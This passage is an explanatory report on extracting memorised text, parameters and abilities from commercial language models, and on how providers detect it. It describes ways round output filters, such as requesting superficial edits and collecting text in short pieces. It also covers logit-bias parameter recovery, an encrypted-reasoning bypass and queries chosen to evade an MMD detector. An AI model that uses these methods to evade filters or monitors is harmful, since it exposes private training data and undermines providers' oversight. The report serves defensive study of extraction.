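Several providers appear to use such filters. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that the coding assistant Copilot blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with a training example. Liu and colleagues sometimes got an empty answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a notice naming the book it had started to recite. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024)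 inferred from blocked and delayed answers that OpenAI was probably combining suffix arrays with a Bloom filter. OpenAI's filtering blocked some *New York Times* articles but let others through.

### Why near-copies pass

A filter that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row, or roughly 38 words, will miss a passage with one word in every 20 changed. Ippolito and colleagues got memorised code past Copilot's filter by asking for superficial changes, such as different variable names. Copilot sometimes made small changes without being asked, so users who weren't trying to evade the filter could also receive near-copies.

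Barbero and colleagues later found that comparing characters missed at least nine tenths of the training data they could identify with embeddings. In one case, a model repeated a multiple-choice maths question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer options. The similarity score was 0.70 when comparing characters, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, but 0.986 when comparing embeddings.

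An embedding check would catch more near-copies, but it could also flag legitimate answers that are close in meaning to a training document, especially if the company trained the model to give such answers. Barbero and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.95 by reading examples, and they used it to measure memorisation, not to filter live answers. A model's owner would have to set a cut-off using its own traffic.

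The scoring method that Ahmed and colleagues used for books offers a compromise. It finds exact matches, joins those separated by no more than two words, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins matches up to ten words apart and keeps those with at least 100 matching words. A filter built this way would catch copies with scattered changes without flagging every answer on the same subject, but it would miss a full paraphrase.

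Filters also need to check more than one answer at a time. Ahmed and colleagues avoided some refusals and filters by keeping each answer short. If a filter allows up to 200 words of matching text, someone can collect a long document 150 words at a time. Joining the last 20 answers in a conversation before checking them would detect this, and a running total of matching text for each account would catch someone who opens a new conversation every time.

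Blocking a model's output can reveal something about private training data. Freeman and colleagues could tell whether OpenAI's filter covered an article by asking the model to repeat it and timing the response. An outsider could use the same method on a model fine-tuned with patient records to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Having the filter ignore text that the user supplied prevents this. The filter should also run on every answer, so that a delay reveals nothing, and should never name the source it matched.

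### Request patterns that suggest extraction

Most of these experiments involved a great deal of repetition, which a provider could look for in its logs.

| Experiment | What the attacker repeated | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, *Harry Potter* | Slightly altered versions of one opening request | 258 and 5,179 times, for the two models that refused at first |
| Ahmed and colleagues, *Harry Potter* | Requests to continue | 31 to 480 times |
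| Liu and colleagues | The same plot summary | 100 times per excerpt |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same instruction with the same first word | 2,000 times per word |

A monitor can find identical prompts by storing a hash of each one and counting repeats. Finding altered versions requires a looser comparison that ignores capitalization, punctuation and word order, or one that uses embeddings. The count should cover all accounts together. Suppose the chance of extracting a record is 0.01% per attempt and the provider limits each account to 1,000 attempts at the same prompt. One account has a 9.5% chance of getting the record, but forty accounts working together have a 98% chance.

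There is little evidence that such counts would work in practice. These experiments measured how much text an attacker could recover, but included no honest users, so they could not measure false alarms. Ordinary use could trigger them, since developers send the same prompt hundreds of times to test an application, and a novelist may ask a model to continue dozens of times in an afternoon. The accounts of Copilot's and OpenAI's filters come from outsiders who probed them, so they give no detection or false positive rates either.

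Combining signals should reduce the false alarms. The novelist's continuations will rarely match protected text, whereas a run of 50 continuations that each contain a partial match is hard to explain as innocent use. But some leaks leave no pattern to detect. A record with a 16.2% chance of appearing per attempt takes about six attempts on average, which looks like a user retrying a bad answer. The owner's best chance of finding that record is to calculate its probability before release.

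## Copying a model through its answers

Most of a model's value lies in what it can do, and only a small part in the passages it has memorised. Someone with enough of its answers can copy its abilities too. Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or to copy its behaviour.

People who copy models want different things. Someone who recovers the exact parameters has a copy that gives the same output for every input. A fraudster may only need a copy that gives the same answers as a bank's fraud detector, including the wrong ones, to practise on before trying the real detector. A rival company usually wants the model's abilities and doesn't care whether its copy agrees with the original. Suppose the detector judges 90% of transactions correctly and a copy judges 92% correctly. A rival bank would prefer the copy, but the two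 could disagree on 2% to 18% of transactions. Near 18%, the copy would be of little use to the fraudster.

### Solving for the parameters

An attacker can work out a simple model's parameters with school algebra, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their easiest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p:

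p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)))

Many prediction services returned this probability as a confidence score. Taking ln(p / (1 − p)) undoes the last step and gives the total, so every answer supplies one linear equation. The unknowns are d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others.

An attacker can copy a logistic regression model with two inputs in three queries. When both inputs are zero, the service returns a probability of 0.1192. Its log-odds are −2, so the bias b is −2. When only the first input is set to 1, the service returns 0.2689, which has log-odds of −1, so the first weight is −1 − (−2) = 1. When only the second input is set to 1, it returns 0.6225, which has log-odds of 0.5, so the second weight is 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5.

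Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's prediction service with 650 queries in about 70 seconds. A limit on query volume could hardly catch an attack that small. Withholding the score and returning only the decision makes the attack longer but doesn't prevent it. The attacker can take an accepted input and a rejected one and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find the point where the decision flips. Each such point gives an equation, as a score does. For a model with 100 input features and 20 halvings per point, copying the decisions takes about 2,000 queries, compared with 101 when the service returns scores.

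*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) was the first work to recover exact parameters from commercial language models, though only from their last layer. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of hidden numbers (2,048 in OpenAI's Babbage). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Babbage's list of scores is therefore always a weighted sum of the same 2,048 matrix columns, whatever the prompt. With two hidden numbers and three tokens, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane.

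The researchers collected scores for many random prompts and used singular value decomposition to count the independent directions in them. The count stops growing when it reaches the number of hidden numbers, which OpenAI had not published. The directions also give the matrix, apart from one ambiguity. A model that mixes its hidden numbers and undoes the mixing in its last layer produces exactly the same scores, so nobody can tell the two models apart from their scores.

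The services reported probabilities for only a few likely tokens, but they let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers could raise chosen tokens into the reported list a few at a time, then subtract the adjustment. They extracted the last layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20 in total. They also found the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped the adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported.

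These two attacks are now mainly of historical interest, but the research has continued. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) recovered nearly a million parameters of an image classifier from its decisions alone. That network is far smaller than a leading language model. A company can also copy a language model's abilities more easily, without recovering its parameters.

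### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation needs only the text of a model's answers. The copier collects many tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad answers and trains their own model (the student) to make the remaining answers more probable. Developers routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. The copier can also use the teacher without training the student to copy its words, either to generate new tasks or to grade the student's attempts so that training rewards the ones with high marks.

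Early imitations were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results because the models had picked up ChatGPT's style, but the models hardly improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

Reasoning models made distillation more effective. They write out long working before they answer, and a student trained on that working can learn how to reach an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter starting model. After reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers, the model solved 47.0% of the problems from a US mathematics competition. The starting model solved 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000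 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of the working, so an outsider should expect a smaller gain.

Commercial providers often hide a model's reasoning and show customers a summary. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a test of how well this protects a model, which OpenAI reported in a November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model with a teacher in the class of Astra, its leading model. The copy that learned from the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than the one that learned from summaries and final answers. This comparison measures how much hiding the reasoning reduces what a student learns. To measure how much a student still gains from the summaries, OpenAI would also need a student that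 had no teacher.

### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

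MiniMax's requests were mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot's also covered data analysis, operating a computer and understanding images, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and reword politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship. MiniMax's total is about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train student models in its own experiment, while DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of that number of examples.

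Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over large pools of fraudulent accounts, both with Anthropic and on cloud platforms that offer Claude, and replace any account that Anthropic closes. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how it separated the two when counting exchanges, so the totals may include some ordinary use.

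Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Citing Anthropic's figures, the Indian news site ThePrint reports 151 million exchanges attributed to the Chinese technology group Alibaba between May and July. That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts the number of accused companies at seven.

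According to Anthropic, Moonshot also silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's own. The Next Web reports almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did this too, that some conversations contained sensitive information, and that both companies used the answers for training. A company that forwards its users' requests would not have to invent realistic tasks, because its customers supply them.

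Google and OpenAI have reported campaigns too. In February, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a US publication on national security law. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had seen such attacks increase over the preceding year, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article also quotes OpenAI's statement to a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

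In July, a campaign targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's service can send a model's reasoning to a customer's software in encrypted form, so that a later request can continue from it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the campaign's operators copied this encrypted data from one conversation into another, where they got the model to write it out as plain text. They didn't have to break the encryption, because OpenAI's own system decrypted the data.

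OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. It has since fixed the bug that allowed one conversation to decrypt another's reasoning. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw in August, and OpenAI says other companies' models have it too.

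The US government has made similar accusations since April, when the White House wrote in a memo quoted by Lawfare that foreign groups, mostly in China, were distilling US models on an industrial scale. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on the campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies assert that these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

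According to the advisory, Chinese companies send requests through the providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, and aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user. They also use grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations" and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers for signs that a provider is deliberately degrading them, a countermeasure the agencies recommend.

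### Why the traffic can look ordinary

Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts gives an idea of how busy each account was.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 690 in all |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 a day |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 a day |
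| OpenAI campaign, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

An account that sends 850 requests a day sends one about every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody types that much, but an ordinary business application or a developer running several coding agents can easily send more. The accounts in Moonshot's relay were less active than many office workers. These figures are averages and individual accounts vary, but any limit low enough to catch most of the accounts in the last two rows would also catch a large share of honest customers.

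The wording of the requests is not much more distinctive. Anthropic gives an example, similar to the prompts it saw, that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. A company that sells data-analysis software might put the same instruction at the start of every customer's request, thousands of times a day. Anthropic was suspicious because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

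Coordination among accounts is better evidence of copying than repetition, since an honest software company has little reason to spread its traffic over hundreds of accounts in false names. But a proxy service coordinates its accounts whoever its customers are. A programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with code, and can't buy Claude directly, may share network addresses and payment details with a distiller. Proof that an account belongs to a fraudulent network justifies closing it, but doesn't show that its user was training a model.

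Relayed conversations are the hardest to recognise because the questions come from a rival's real customers. A provider that suspects a relay could ask the rival's chatbot a question containing a unique invented phrase, then search its own logs for the phrase. A match would identify an account the rival uses and show that it forwards questions, but not what it does with the answers.

### Linking accounts to companies

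A provider's logs contain prompts, answers, times, network addresses and payment details. To name the company responsible, the provider needs further evidence, and the strength of that evidence varies between the cases.

For DeepSeek, Anthropic cites identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, and says request metadata led it to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. It also saw nearly half of the MiniMax traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

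Metadata that leads to named employees is strong evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has published only a summary. The rapid switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, since many enthusiastic customers also switch quickly.

OpenAI is more cautious about the July campaign. It links only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and isn't sure the rest is related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

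The advisory comes from three government agencies, but its account of DeepSeek contains an obvious error. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. It also includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the end date is wrong. They also list the models and abilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot supposedly took without explaining how they know. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, but it makes this missing evidence matter more.

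### How much the answers explain

Even perfect attribution would only prove that a company collected the answers. Training happens on the company's own computers, where the provider has no logs.

The dispute is sharpest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling US models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in just 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

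This is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, but Fable could still have played a smaller role. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, shows that Fable had already launched on 9 June, before a US export order took it offline from 12 June to 1 July. Training on a teacher's answers also usually comes late in a model's development. Two weeks is far too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be enough for a last round of fine-tuning.

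Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, attributes K3's improvement to the company's own architecture (李, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 2026). Moonshot says its structural changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Because Ball works for a competitor, his concession is stronger evidence than Moonshot's own denial. The Chinese government has also rejected the accusation, insisting that the country's AI industry made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

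Both sides could be partly right, because a company can design its own architecture, train its own model on trillions of tokens and still use a rival's answers at the end. The amount of data can't settle the dispute. The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that would be roughly 46 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a training set of 20 trillion, the size Huang uses as an example. That share is tiny, but DeepSeek's student models improved greatly after training on only 800,000 examples.

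Just Security's article argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies, yet it accepts that the gain from a campaign is hard to measure from outside. The gain probably depends on the ability targeted, the student model's design and the company's skill in using the data. The clearest test would compare the same model trained with and without the collected answers, but only the accused companies could run it. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on extracted abilities, and the agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. Both claims therefore go well beyond what a provider's logs can show. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, which its claim would help to justify. The accused companies have just as clear a reason to play down what they took.

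People who accept the accusations disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of US models they distill. Both views can be true if detection cuts off future answers, since a provider can't take back the answers a student model has already learned from.

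People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Some of the experts Shen quotes object that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Others, including Elon Musk, have called it hypocritical for companies that trained on other people's writing to complain. Just Security replies that copyright holders can sue AI companies in US courts, and that using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts is a different kind of conduct. A provider can enforce its terms of service whichever side is right, but it should not describe every breach as theft.

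### Recognising a distilled model

Logs record the answers but not whether someone trained a model on them, so evidence of that might come from the student model itself. A chatbot that introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence, because the web is full of chatbot transcripts and a model can pick up the name from ordinary training data. Similar phrasing is weak evidence for the same reason.

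A statistical watermark gives a better test. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens are favoured, and the teacher outputs those slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on the text can acquire a weaker form of the same bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected this bias in open models even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The probability of such a result by chance was below one in 100,000.

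Suppose the key favours half of the vocabulary and a tester scores 10,000 independent token choices by a suspect model. A model not trained on watermarked text should pick about 5,000 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect model picks 5,200, that count is four standard deviations above the expected number. A count at least that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

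The test works only if the provider was already watermarking its answers when the copier collected them, and rewriting the answers with another model may weaken the signal. The test also misses some kinds of distillation. A student model that learned from the scores Claude gave its work would have copied almost none of Claude's words, so it would inherit hardly any of the watermark.

A positive result shows that the teacher's text was in the training data, but the student's developer could have found that text on public websites. To rule this out, a provider could use a separate key for a group of suspicious accounts. If the student later favours the tokens chosen by that key, its training data probably included answers given to those accounts. Assigning a key to every account would be more precise in principle, but each key would then mark much less text. Searching 10,000 keys would also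 have about a 27% chance of producing a false match as strong as the match in the example.

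## Detecting and limiting model extraction in API traffic

A watermark can show that a rival trained on a provider's answers, but only after the rival releases its model. To stop the rival sooner, the provider has to recognise the collection of answers in its application programming interface (API) traffic, the requests that customers' software sends to the provider's model.

### Distances between one user's queries

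In 2019, Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, an early detector of extraction attacks on image classifiers. For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar picture that the same user has already sent in the same class. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Many attacks of the time made new pictures by slightly altering old ones, which distorted the distribution. PRADA applies a standard normality test to each user's distances and raises an alarm if they deviate too far from a normal distribution.

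PRADA works poorly on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran its original version on text queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not distinguish between the two. One likely reason is that honest software often puts every request into the same template, producing many near-identical queries, while an attacker who takes sentences from Wikipedia sends varied, natural text. The distances between queries can therefore be unusual in either direction. An adapted version that raised alarms for unusually high scores as well as low ones detected 30.4 percentage points more attacks on average.

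### Comparing a batch of queries with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues built a detector that judges a whole window of queries at once. It needs past queries that the provider believes are honest, but no examples of attacks. The software embeds the past queries and the incoming ones, then measures how far apart the two groups are with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m normal queries x and n incoming queries y, the squared MMD is

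MMD² = 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the cases in which i = j. The function k measures the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The software adds the average similarity within the normal batch to the average similarity within the incoming batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If all three averages are 0.50, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0, so the batches look alike. If the incoming queries are more similar to each other (0.60) and less similar to the normal queries (0.45), the result is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.20. The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues averaged the results for four widths so that the detector would not depend on a single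 width.

To set the threshold, the software compares pairs of honest batches 1,000 times and takes the 95th percentile of the results. It then compares each incoming window with 20 honest batches of the same size and raises an alarm if the average result is above the threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 pairings of normal and attack queries, using windows of 1,500 queries. The attacks came from four published extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, prompts about reading passages, and text derived from Wikipedia. The table compares the detector with three older methods, which the researchers adapted to the same windows. The last four columns give the share of windows detected when attackers sent 5%, 10%, 25% or all of the queries.

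| Detector | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal queries, giving less weight to directions in which normal queries vary more. It detected more of the windows with 5% attack traffic, but flagged 47 times as many windows with no attack traffic. SEAT checks for pairs of very similar queries.

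### Why the false positive rate is so low

A threshold at the 95th percentile of comparisons on honest traffic would normally give a false positive rate of about 5%. The measured rate was much lower because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each incoming window's score is the average of 20 comparisons. Averages vary less than single results, so a window of honest traffic rarely exceeds the threshold.

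A rough calculation gives a similar figure. When the software compares two honest batches of equal size, about a quarter of the random variance comes from the incoming window alone. The rest depends on the honest batch chosen for comparison, and averaging over 20 such batches divides that part by 20. The variance falls to 1/4 + (3/4)/20 = 0.29 of its original value, and the standard deviation to 0.54. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.64 of the original standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.1 of the smaller ones. An honest window would exceed that about once in 1,000 times. MMD results have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so a measured rate of three in 1,000 is not surprising.

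A provider that uses this method therefore can't read the percentile as a false positive rate. To choose a rate in advance, it should set the threshold using honest windows scored the same way as incoming ones, with averages of 20. Lowering the threshold catches more diluted attacks. In a test on five of the pairings, moving it to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attack traffic from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from 0% to 1.6%.

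The low rate depends on very uniform traffic, though. The normal queries mostly came from public datasets for a single task, such as classifying film reviews or news articles, and the software drew each honest window from the same dataset as the baseline. Real traffic changes with the time of day, the school year and the arrival of large customers. The 2,100 honest windows also provide less evidence than 2,100 independent windows would. BoolQ, one of the datasets, has about 16,000 questions, and Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. If they used all of BoolQ, any two windows drawn from that fifth would share about 700 of their 1,500 questions.

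### How large a window has to be

The detector missed nearly all diluted attacks when windows were small. With 100 queries per window, it detected 1.2% of windows with 5% attack traffic and 4.8% of those with 10%. With 1,500 queries per window, it detected 74.4% and 93.6% on the same five pairings.

This is because, if attackers send a share ρ of the queries, the expected squared MMD is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic. It is 1/100 of that value at a 10% share and 1/400 at 5%. Random variation in an honest window's score is roughly inversely proportional to the window's size, so when the attackers' share halves, a provider needs a window about four times as large to detect them equally well.

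This is a problem for a provider that monitors each account separately. The accounts in the campaign OpenAI stopped in July averaged two prompts a day, so each would take about two years to fill a window of 1,500 prompts. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 690 exchanges in total, too few to fill the window.

Pooling all customers' traffic fills windows quickly but makes the attack a smaller share of each one. If distillers sent 1% of all requests, a provider would need windows of about 150,000 queries to match the detector's performance when they send 10%. With windows that large, the detector could also raise an alarm over a harmless change of the same size, such as a new translation company sending 1% of the traffic, because it responds to any change in the mix of queries, whatever their purpose.

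The most useful window is therefore drawn from a group of accounts that probably belong together, so linking accounts is an important part of detection.

### When the baseline already contains an attack

A provider can't be sure that its past traffic contained no attack queries, especially if an extraction campaign has been running for months. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the baseline, recalculated the threshold and repeated the test.

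| Attack queries in the baseline | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the baseline queries were attacks, the detector treated windows with the same share as normal and flagged most windows with no attack queries. It flagged about 60% of windows whose share of attack queries was five percentage points above or below the baseline's, and at least 90% when the difference was ten points.

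A sudden rise in alarms could therefore mean that an attack has stopped. If a provider closes a large distillation network but keeps its old baseline, the remaining legitimate traffic will look abnormal. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries, controlling what is added to it, and regularly comparing recent legitimate batches with each other. A provider could build the trusted set from the queries of long-standing customers whose identity it has checked. That set might not represent newer customers well, so the provider would need to test it on their traffic too.

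### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One method penalised queries that raised the MMD, and the other picked queries close to the region the detector accepts.

| Choice of queries | Detected at 5% attack traffic | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original |
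|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.0% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty for a high MMD | 70.0% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to normal queries | 78.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The attacker became only slightly harder to detect and got a much worse copy of the model. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over that baseline. The detector still caught every case in which attack traffic made up 10% or more of a window.

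This was a single small task, and Liu and colleagues say stronger attackers could paraphrase their queries or choose them from a larger pool. A company that forwards its own customers' questions, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did, doesn't face this tradeoff, so detecting it requires evidence other than the wording of the queries.

### How a provider links accounts

Shared payment details, network addresses, timing and prompt structure can link accounts to each other. Anthropic reported in February that it had built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and classifiers to detect patterns of distillation, including requests for the model to write out its reasoning. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching three more signals of how heavily an account uses the service.

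| Signal | Why it may indicate distillation | Honest customers who may also trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | One buyer is paying for many supposedly separate accounts | A company paying for its staff |
| Shared network address | The requests pass through the same proxy or office | Students at a university |
| Coordinated timing | Software is spreading one workload over many accounts | Businesses whose jobs all start on the hour |
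| Same prompt structure | One program is generating the requests | Users of the same popular coding tool |
| Maximum use from the first day | A new account has taken over the work of a closed one | A company moving from another provider |
| Heavy use relative to the subscription | Several people or programs are sharing one subscription | A developer running agents overnight |
| Throughput typical of a large company | A supposed individual is working on an industrial scale | A small firm whose product has become popular |

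Most of these coincidences mean little on their own, because a large service has so many pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some detail, about 500,000 pairs will share it by accident. If they have an independent one-in-a-million chance of sharing a second detail, only 0.5 pairs are expected to share both by accident. Real signals are rarely independent; people in the same office, for example, share both an address and working hours. A provider should therefore prefer to combine different kinds of signals, such as a payment card and a synchronised schedule.

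A shared detail is stronger evidence of a connection when few other accounts share it. Two accounts that use the same little-used server are more strongly linked than two that share a mobile network's address with thousands of other users. If a provider treats these links equally, it will soon group unrelated accounts. One account shares an address with a second, which shares a prompt template with a third, and eventually a single group contains half the customers. A provider can avoid this by ignoring details that many accounts share and by requiring at least two kinds of link before grouping accounts.

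Software can compare prompt structures by replacing names, numbers and pasted documents with placeholders, then looking for accounts that send the same or nearly the same remaining text. This would link requests that put different data into the same instruction.

Closing an account can produce evidence, because proxy networks replace the accounts they lose. If a new account appears minutes after a ban, uses the same template and immediately runs at its limit, it is probably continuing the banned account's work. An honest customer banned by mistake might do the same, but would usually open one new account rather than hundreds.

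The MMD test is much more useful once accounts are linked. Three hundred accounts with 690 requests each would together fill 138 windows of 1,500 queries, although none would fill a window alone. The detector caught every window with at least 25% attack queries, so the group could mix in a good deal of honest traffic and still be detected. The provider should form these groups from payments, network addresses and timing, and leave the prompts for the MMD test. If it groups accounts by similar prompts, their queries will differ from general traffic for that reason, and the test result will mostly reflect how the group was chosen.

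Distillers also spread their work over several providers, so each sees only part of a campaign. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell access. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudulent accounts used most often.

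### Protecting the reasoning

A provider can also reduce how much data an attacker gets from each request. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The methods focus on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers.

Anthropic measured the value of this reasoning by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full text therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points, but the student trained on summaries could still do most of what the other could.

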